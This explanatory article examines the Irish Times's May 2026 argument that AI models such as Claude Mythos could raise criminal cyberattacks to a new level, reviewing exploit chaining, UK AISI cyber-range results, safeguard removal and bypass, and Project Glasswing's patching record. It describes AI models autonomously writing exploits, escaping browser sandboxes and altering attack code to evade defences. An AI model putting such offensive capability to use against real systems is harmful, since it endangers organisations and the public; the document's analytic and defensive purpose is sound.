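# The Irish Times on Claude Mythos and the criminal cyberattack threat (May 2026)

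## What the Irish Times argued, and what had happened by 28 May 2026

Claude Mythos Preview ("Mythos") is an artificial intelligence model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic at first withheld it from the public because it was skilled at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. On 28 May, the Irish Times, a Dublin daily newspaper, published an explainer that mainly argued that advances in AI such as Mythos could raise the criminal cyber threat to a new level. The newspaper set out what this meant for companies, regulators, the State and the general public, and it expected a national and international debate.

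The claim is about crime, whereas much of the official worry that spring was about criminals and hostile states together. In April the director of Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (the Irish NCSC), Richard Browne, and officials of the Defence Forces warned the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, about both, according to the OECD's *Irish Cybersecurity Leaders Warn of AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents. Evidence about spies therefore only partly supports what the newspaper argued. The claim is also about what could happen, so no number of months without an attack would disprove it. The Irish Times (2026) still used the future tense in an editorial of 6 December, which said that new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) "look like they will create serious threats". Testing the claim requires making it more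 definite, which takes some knowledge of how attacks on software work.

### From a flaw to an attack to a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone do something they aren't permitted to do. Large programs contain many mistakes, but most are only a nuisance. Anthropic used Mythos to find a vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The flaw was 27 years old, and OpenBSD has a reputation as one of the most secure operating systems.

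An attacker who knows about a vulnerability still has to write an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of it, and this is often harder than finding the vulnerability. A single flaw may only let the attacker read a small piece of memory, for example, or overwrite a few bytes. Specialists call a small, dependable capability like this an exploit primitive. To take over a machine, an attacker usually has to combine several primitives into a chain, with each step making the next possible. Anthropic reported that Mythos had done this in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and had gone from an ordinary user's access to complete control.

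An attacker who has an exploit must still get it to somebody's computer, move from there through the rest of the network, and find something worth stealing or locking. Criminals who use ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so they can demand payment, must then negotiate as well. Some of their attacks don't use an exploit at all.

Defenders fix a vulnerability with a patch, a software update that removes it. The maker has to learn of the flaw and write, test and publish the patch, and then every user has to install it. Until the maker has a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning the maker does not know of it or has only just learned of it. Even after the patch is published, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and attack whoever has not yet updated. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*,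 expected the near-term rise in attacks to come from known but unpatched flaws, because AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. Many organisations wait before installing an update, to see whether it breaks anything for others. An interviewee in Insurance Business' *Mythos may not be an evil AI hacker* considered that habit dangerous once attackers work at machine speed. The maker of a legacy system, meaning old software or hardware still in use, may no longer produce patches for it.

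### Why criminals had needed scarce skill

Memex's *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) describes hacking as an arcane craft until fairly recently. Lone hobbyists practised it in the 1980s, organised criminal networks in the 2000s and states by the 2010s, and all of them needed people with real technical ability, who were rare. These people had to read code for days to find a flaw, and, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's analysis *How Claude's Mythos AI model may cause security issues for your money* points out, they often needed further expertise to turn it into a reliable attack. Skilled criminals partly made up for the shortage by selling tools and services to unskilled ones, but a gap remained between the average criminal and a highly capable one.

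If a model can do the searching and write the exploits, that gap narrows. The RTÉ analysis describes a shift from a skills problem to a scale problem, in which computing power limits an attacker more than labour does. A gang that once probed systems one at a time could probe thousands.

The same analysis raises a serious difficulty with this reasoning. Citing the Guardian, it notes that many successful attacks rely on weak passwords, missing updates, poor login checks or a convincing lie. If most crime never needed a zero-day, a machine that finds zero-days removes an obstacle that was not stopping most criminals. It would help the ambitious few, which may matter a great deal to a bank but have little effect on the number of attacks in a year. AI also helps with ordinary crime, however. The interviewee in Insurance Business described people who could not write code using AI to generate scripts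 and improve their fraudulent emails. This does not require Mythos or anything close to it, so the threat from AI-assisted crime could grow without Mythos having much to do with it, and it would be a mistake to attribute every such crime to models of that class.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos is a general-purpose model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, attributes its skill at attack to its skill at programming, since a model that writes and reasons about code very well, and can work through long tasks alone, can also find flaws in it. This matters for the Irish Times's argument because every large AI developer is trying to make its models better at programming, and a rival could therefore build a model capable of hacking without intending to.

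Anthropic reported that in a few weeks it had used Mythos to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos worked without human steering to find nearly all of the flaws whose details Anthropic published and to develop many of the exploits. Besides the OpenBSD and Linux flaws, it found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing the flaw five million times without detecting it. For many flaws still awaiting a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

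Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that, in Anthropic's internal testing, the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into primitives and combine them into complete attacks caused more concern than its ability to find flaws. They give this as a main reason for the limited release. Anthropic feared that without safeguards such abilities could make cyberattacks of all kinds "much more frequent and destructive". It said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It aimed eventually to release models of the same class widely, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these first on a less risky model.

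In the meantime it gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic listed twelve launch members, itself among them:

- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA
- the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports freely available software

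More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Press reports that spring often gave the total as about 40. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives roughly 50 initial partners, which fits the launch announcement better. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

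Very few organisations in Europe had access to Mythos. In the United States, JPMorganChase had access, and other banks had confirmed that they were testing the model. TNO's *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026), which the Dutch research organisation published the day after the explainer, is therefore not quite right that only major US technology companies had access. *Claude Mythos*, a report by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, adds that a small number of UK banks had recently received it. Most of the companies and regulators the Irish Times had in mind could not examine the model themselves. Anthropic announced about 150 further places on 2 June, five days after the explainer.

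That left room for doubt. A senior European banker told the Financial Times in April that the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, but that it was too early to know. Some sceptics say AI companies have used warnings about their own products as marketing, and Forvis Mazars calls that view legitimate. The suspicion is fair, since a model described as too dangerous to release attracts attention. It does less to undermine the technical claims, because others can check the flaws. Anthropic reported the three described here to the software's maintainers, who patched them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had also run its own tests, and rates the model a step up from its predecessors in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

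### Seven weeks of warnings

The order of events in between explains why a general newspaper would take up such a technical matter.

- On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- Within days the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, convened an urgent meeting with the heads of large American banks. IT Brief UK names Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. British regulators held urgent talks of their own with banks, as the Irish Examiner's *Powerful AI should not be released without safeguards* relates.
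- On 13 April came the first Irish official response, a statement from the National Cyber Security Centre, which judged that defenders had the advantage for the time being. RTÉ's *Irish cybersecurity watchdog issues update on new Anthropic AI model* carried it to a wider public.
- In mid-April finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Mythos dominated the talk instead, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report that the Dublin paper reprinted.
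- On 13 May Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, urged euro area banks to prepare quickly. Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports that those banks had no access to the model.
- By 24 May the European Central Bank had called an urgent meeting with banks, an event that the OECD's *ECB Convenes Emergency Meeting Over AI Cyber Threat to Banks* records under that date.
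- On 28 May the Irish Times published its explainer.

These events are warnings and precautions, not crimes. They come mostly from people who supervise banks, several of whom had not been able to try the model. The seven institutions were all reacting to one company's announcement, so their warnings are not independent evidence. The warnings still deserve some weight, because some US authorities reportedly had access to Mythos and the American banks were using it to find real faults. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that it showed "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed".

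### What would have to be true

The argument that AI will raise the criminal threat, with consequences for the general public, can be set out as four claims:

1. The models are capable enough to do the work of skilled attackers.
2. Criminals can get hold of that capability.
3. Defenders cannot fix flaws fast enough to make up for it.
4. The resulting harm reaches ordinary people.

The full argument depends on all four claims. If somebody thinks each is 80 per cent likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. That person's true figure would probably be higher, because the claims are not independent. A more capable model finds flaws faster, which puts more strain on defenders, and it also gives criminals a stronger reason to try to get it. But the figure cannot be higher than 80 per cent, and a good case for one claim does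 not establish the others. Much of the coverage in April and May established something about capability and then moved directly to the danger for the public.

Whether a model is "capable enough" depends on the target. Finding a flaw in published code, with unlimited attempts and nobody watching, is different from breaking into a company whose security staff are alert and able to cut the connection. Models other than Mythos Preview also count, since the newspaper wrote of advances such as Mythos. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

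Criminals could obtain such a capability by stealing the model, breaking into someone else's account, using prompts to get around a publicly available model's safeguards, or waiting for a less careful developer to release an equally capable model. Anthropic itself expected that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread. There were two early signs of this, though neither shows a criminal gang using such a model. In the week of the Washington meetings, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced that it was sharing its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with vetted users, so Anthropic would not be the only company with a restricted model of this general kind. RTÉ also mentions reports that Anthropic had investigated possible unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor's systems.

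In May, the claim about defenders was the one most open to reasonable disagreement. The model can find the same flaws for defenders as for attackers, and defenders had access to it first. This gave Anthropic some optimism, and it hoped to give defenders a lasting advantage. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find as many as possible, then repair them and distribute the fixes, and only the finding had become dramatically easier. Each discovery also adds work for maintainers, some of whom are volunteers. The World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026) reports that banks in the US, the EU and Japan were hurrying to fix vulnerabilities in May, with the pressure greatest where systems were old. According to an earlier Irish Times article, consumers and businesses could expect a slew of software updates.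 Whether defenders' early access helps depends on how quickly people install those updates.

A company can suffer an expensive attack that its customers never notice. Ordinary people are affected when a hospital cancels appointments, a payment system stops, or a fraudster gets their stolen personal data. Some of this harm doesn't require a software flaw. A convincing fake message can be enough for a fraudster to empty someone's bank account.

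"A whole new level" could mean more attacks, more skilled attackers, new targets or greater damage, and any of these could increase without the others. Automation might double the number of attempted attacks while defenders repel nearly all of the additional ones. If attackers became more skilled, gangs with no record of sophisticated work would suddenly use zero-days or long chains of exploits. New targets would be organisations that were never worth a week of an expert's time, such as a small school or a supplier running an obscure program. Obscurity protects these organisations less once a machine can study their software.

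Greater damage matters most to the public and is probably the hardest to measure. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year and admits that the figure is difficult to estimate. A 10% rise would add $50 billion, yet could be too small to detect, given the uncertainty of the estimate. AI models were also improving quickly at these tasks before Mythos, as the AI Security Institute notes, and criminals were already using the models they could get. The attacks of 2026 would represent a new level only if they differed in number, skill, targets or cost from what the trend in earlier years had given people reason to expect.

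## Controlled tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems

The claim that AI models can do the work of skilled attackers is the easiest of the four to test, because a researcher can give a model a target, let it work alone and count how often it gets in. Anthropic ran such tests before it announced Mythos, and AISI published its own results in the same month. In some tests, the model works on a single program. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence skills safely. A range is closer to a real break-in than a single program is, but it still leaves out a lot, and those omissions matter as much as the scores.

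### Anthropic's tests on single programs

Anthropic's most striking result comes from a test on the web browser Firefox. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the browser that runs the small programs inside web pages, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed them in its next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times and partially succeeded another 29 times by gaining control of the processor's registers. The 181 are successful attempts, not different flaws, but the increase is still very large for models released so close together.

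The browser in this test lacked its sandbox and some other protections. A sandbox confines the code from a web page, so that an attacker who takes over the page still can't reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6's crude exploits under similar conditions and said that Firefox's full defences would have been effective against them, though attackers sometimes escape sandboxes. So the 181 successes are evidence about one stage of an attack on a browser. Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos wrote an exploit that chained four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. This single case doesn't show how often Mythos can do so, and the researchers worked alongside the model on the later stages of some browser exploits.

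A broader test gave a similar result. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand freely available software projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. With one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten programs, all of them fully patched. Ten out of 7,000 is a low rate, but a patient attacker with a computer can make that many attempts, which is more than any human expert would make.

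A model tested on known flaws may already have been trained on the answer. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos to exploit certain old flaws in the Linux kernel, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. Zero-days avoid this problem because nobody has written about them. The researchers therefore put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they pointed each copy of the model at a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain mistakes. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

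This process uncovered the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which was in code that tracks which pieces of data have arrived over a network connection. The flaw involved two mistakes. One was harmless in nearly every circumstance. The other seemed impossible to trigger, because a single number would have had to meet two conditions that appeared to contradict each other. Mythos found that the first mistake made it possible to trigger the second. Finding this connection took more than spotting a careless line of code, which helps explain why careful reviewers missed the flaw for so long.

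Anthropic's search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings besides the flaw. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the fair measure of the cost. That is still much less than a company would pay a team of specialists for comparable work, although it excludes the cost of the people who set up the search and checked its results.

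Two other results are relevant to whether such a model could replace scarce skill. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They were still professional engineers at an AI company, so little can be concluded from their experience about what a petty fraudster could do. The researchers also gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. This fits Chmura's expectation about known but unpatched flaws.

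Mythos found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. Its working Linux exploits required the attacker to already have an ordinary user's access. Mythos also found a flaw in a program that isolates a cloud provider's customers from one another, but couldn't turn it into a working attack. Based on their results as a whole, Carlini and colleagues distinguish between defences that make an attack impossible unless the attacker finds another flaw to get round them and defences that only make it tedious. Tedium doesn't deter a model, so defences that work mainly by wearing an attacker out may lose much of their value.

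All of this comes from the company that sells the model. When it published, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so the company withheld nearly all the details. It paid outside specialists to check 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This supports the company's claims about the flaws but doesn't establish how well the model can attack a whole organisation. AISI's tests are better evidence of that.

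### A small company network with nobody guarding it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Much of its testing has used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos completed them 73% of the time. But these puzzles test one skill at a time, and *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that they are unrealistic, not very complex, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began to build whole networks for its tests.

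One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April, Mythos became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Three of Mythos's attempts reached all 32 steps. Since the average across all ten was 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only a little further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Mythos seems to have sometimes got past whatever had stopped the earlier model, and then been able to complete the remaining steps, rather than being better at every stage. Longer runs might also have helped. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving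 at that limit.

Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, and Mythos failed to complete it in April. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office computing part of the network. Within about a month AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Luck could easily explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, since each version made only ten attempts. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of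 AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

AISI acknowledged that the ranges in its April test had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also began with access to the network, which a criminal would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had network access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A great many small firms probably have weakly defended, vulnerable systems.

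### Why trying five times is not as good as it looks

An attacker can keep trying, so three successes in ten is a more serious result than it may sound. If each try has a 30% chance of success regardless of earlier results, the chance that five tries all fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 83% in five tries and about 97% in ten.

This is a poor estimate for a real network, even if the attempts are independent, because ten attempts are too few to establish the 0.3 success rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%. With those two values, the same formula gives a chance of success within five tries anywhere from 29% to more than 99%.

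Independence is doubtful because all ten attempts were made on the same range, whereas companies differ. If a model succeeded 60% of the time against half of all companies and never against the other half, a single try at a randomly chosen company would work 30% of the time. Five tries at that company would work only about 49% of the time, because repetition doesn't help against a network the model can't find a way through. An attacker who had failed four times would therefore have good reason to expect the fifth try to fail too.

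Defenders make the tries depend on one another in a more direct way. A failed attack leaves traces, and staff who notice them can disconnect machines, change passwords and repair the weakness. Suppose each failure has an even chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. The chance that a try fails unnoticed is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, and the probability of getting in within five tries becomes:

0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) ≈ 0.46

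The even chance is made up as an example, but any realistic figure above zero would lower the 83%. Staff could also interrupt an attack that was going well, which would lower the 0.3 itself. If each of 32 steps carried a 2% risk of detection, an attacker who made no mistakes would finish unnoticed only about 52% of the time.

This is only limited comfort, because a criminal rarely needs to get into one particular company. A gang that tries a thousand companies once each, with a success rate of 1%, can expect ten victims. The 83% figure is probably too high for a single well-run company, and it is hardly any use for judging the threat from a gang that will rob any company it can.

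### Zero Energy

The Last Ones, the network used in the April test, included a route that its designers had planted for models to find, so an obvious objection to the result was that AISI had made the network easy to break into. AISI's next ranges were harder, and on 1 December it published the results from the hardest so far. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

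Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

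AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished; an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines used the figures from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

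Some of the coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. The useful comparison would be with human attackers on the same network, but AISI has published figures only for models.

Succeeding in all twelve runs also does not mean that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in twelve out of twelve runs about one time in twenty. More importantly, all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence about how many other networks of similar quality it could break into.

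The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. AISI observed both Astra models doing original security research, which it had not seen on its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools when they had none that worked. Blocking every known method of attack gives a defender less protection against an attacker that can invent new methods than against one that only repeats known ones.

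The test conditions both helped and hindered the models. Zero Energy had automated security controls but again no staff watching and responding. Because of a set-up mistake, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test doesn't measure breaking in separately from moving around once inside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. The range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search through but no employees to deceive. They also had no internet access, so unlike a real attacker they couldn't look things up or download tools.

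AISI describes the result as a floor, not a ceiling. This seems right for the skills that the range tests, since a model that succeeds every time has not reached its limit. It would be too strong a claim about attacks on a company with an alert security team, because the test did not include such a team.

### Safeguards, and the word "hardened"

AISI switched off the protections that normally make the OpenAI models refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore do not measure what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with those protections in place. Switching them off is a reasonable way to learn what a model can do, but a criminal would still have to get access to that capability.

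Open-weight models make that condition less reassuring because anyone can download and run them, and users can easily bypass their safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. AISI has published no result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy, but if the same lag applied, one might solve it in the spring or early summer of 2027. This projection is based on a short record and could easily be off by months in either direction.

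AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own scale. A model qualifies if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against targets whose owners have deliberately strengthened them. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion. It is one simulated network, so it provides no direct evidence about many real critical systems.

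The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently finds and exploits serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, which the firm considers a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". This result is compatible with AISI's if Zero Energy was hardened to a good professional standard and Irregular's toughest targets were hardened further. There is no agreed measure of hardening, and AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the label "hardened" doesn't show whether a particular hospital or bank would withstand an attack.

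### What happens when somebody is watching

In April AISI said its future work would include ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. In December the ranges still had no staff defending them, so the best-known results don't show how a model would perform against human defenders, though other evidence partly answers that question.

*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) introduced a set of ranges that other researchers can use to repeat the tests, which is valuable because so much of the evidence comes from AI companies and a single government body. The tasks included exploiting real vulnerabilities in web applications and then working through internal networks like those of a large company. Leading models completed what the study calls a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks. This cautious wording suggests that they also failed at many, in contrast to the perfect scores on Zero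 Energy. Some models found vulnerabilities that were not part of the benchmark, and some altered their attack code to get past the defences on individual machines, which shows that automated defences do not reliably stop them.

In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. On evasion, the skill of getting past defences without being discovered, it scored 52%, up from 51%. If this holds more generally, the models have been getting better at breaking in much faster than at staying hidden. In that case, a test range without defenders, which doesn't measure evasion, would exaggerate how much more dangerous a new model is to a company that monitors its network, and would exaggerate it much less for a company that doesn't.

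Many companies fail to notice attackers, or notice them and still fail to stop them. In August the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of two exercises in which its human specialists attacked critical infrastructure organisations at their request. *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (Security Magazine, 2026) reports that security staff at one organisation did not notice the attackers gaining access to several workstations and moving on to other systems. Staff at the other spotted the initial break-in and quarantined it. CISA's team then carried on under the assumption that an attacker had already got in, much as the models did on Zero Energy. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team gained full control of the central system of user accounts at both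 organisations, and that one of them did not know until CISA told it.

In the exercises, alert staff at one of two important organisations stopped a skilled human team from breaking in. This suggests that defenders, whom AISI's ranges lack, can decide the outcome. But the defence there failed once the attackers had a foothold, and the other organisation had no such protection in practice. Two organisations are too few for a general rate, and they had asked for the exercise, so they may have taken security more seriously than most. Still, these results make it hard to argue that the lack of defenders makes AISI's results irrelevant to real networks.

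None of these tests can show how often criminals will succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance that an attempt works. A cyber range test estimates that chance for one model on one network, with a set budget and usually with the safeguards off. It doesn't measure how many criminals have such a model, how many companies they would attack, or whether they would prefer other crimes, such as sending fake invoices. A 1% success rate across tens of thousands of attempts would produce hundreds of victims, far more than a rate near 100% across a handful of attempts.

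## What companies found when they used Mythos on their own software

In February 2026, Mozilla's engineers began searching Firefox for security flaws with Opus 4.6, which led them to fix 22 in version 148. They then tried an early version of Mythos. Version 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026).

The jump from 22 to 271 probably exaggerates the difference between the two models, because in the meantime Mozilla had built a harness, software that lets a model write and run its own tests so it can discard suspected flaws it can't reproduce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better ways of using them. Engineers had already found many flaws by running Opus 4.6 in an early version of the harness.

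Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low. Even with high-severity flaws, an attacker would usually have to chain several together to take over a computer. Mozilla rates a flaw by the kind of crash it causes and doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit it.

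Some of Firefox's defences held. Outside researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which objects in a web program inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had frozen the prototypes instead of repairing each such flaw separately. Its logs showed that the models tried this route many times and failed. This fits Carlini and colleagues' distinction between defences that block an attack and those that only make it tedious.

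Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself. It found about a third of those 111 with Mythos, a third with other models and a third with older techniques. Mozilla kept up, with more than 100 people contributing code, but a software company with five programmers could not have done it this way.

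### Ten thousand flaws and far fewer patches

On 22 May, six days before the Irish Times explainer, Anthropic published the first results of Project Glasswing. Its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software within a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had confirmed or patched.

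It gave much more detail about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table shows its May figures alongside those Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard in November. The May column covers only flaws rated high or critical, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Stage | 22 May, high or critical only | 2 November, all severities |
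|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people had reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Real flaws among those | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 | 629 |

In May, reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 flaws they had examined, or 62%, were high or critical in severity. The rest were less serious than Mythos had estimated, or not real. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 to maintainers without this review.

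Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. With 455 of the 530 still unpatched, that average presumably covers only the flaws already fixed, and would rise once the harder ones were patched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic had said the number was low because maintainers were still early in the 90 days it allowed them before publishing a flaw, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people doing this work were overloaded. The first reason has weakened with time. By November maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, although many of the reports were recent.

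The security firm VulnCheck was harsher. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes. That number comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, whereas the dashboard on the same site shows 629. The dashboard figure is a better guide to how much maintainers have repaired, though it is still small beside 37,966 candidates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, points out that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The public record therefore covers the part of the project where repair depends most on volunteers, and probably makes the project as a whole look slower than it is.

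Garrity's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to projects that ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. By contrast, Anthropic's outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Part of the gap may come from the two groups answering different questions, since a reviewer can confirm that a mistake exists while a maintainer decides that it poses no danger in practice. Curl is also just one project, and an especially well-examined one, though its maintainers still had to read all 34 reports.

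### The work between finding a flaw and removing it

Somebody first has to confirm the flaw by making the program misbehave in the way the report describes. Until recently, most AI-generated reports failed this step. They took almost no effort to produce, but maintainers needed hours to show that they were wrong. Mozilla's harness reduces that work by supplying a test that triggers the flaw. Staff also have to check whether they already know about the flaw or are already fixing it.

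Then they rank it by urgency. A flaw that is urgent in a program exposed to the internet may be trivial in one that runs on an isolated machine, so a model given only the code can't do all of the ranking. Evidence of real attacks also helps. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and sets deadlines for federal bodies to fix them.

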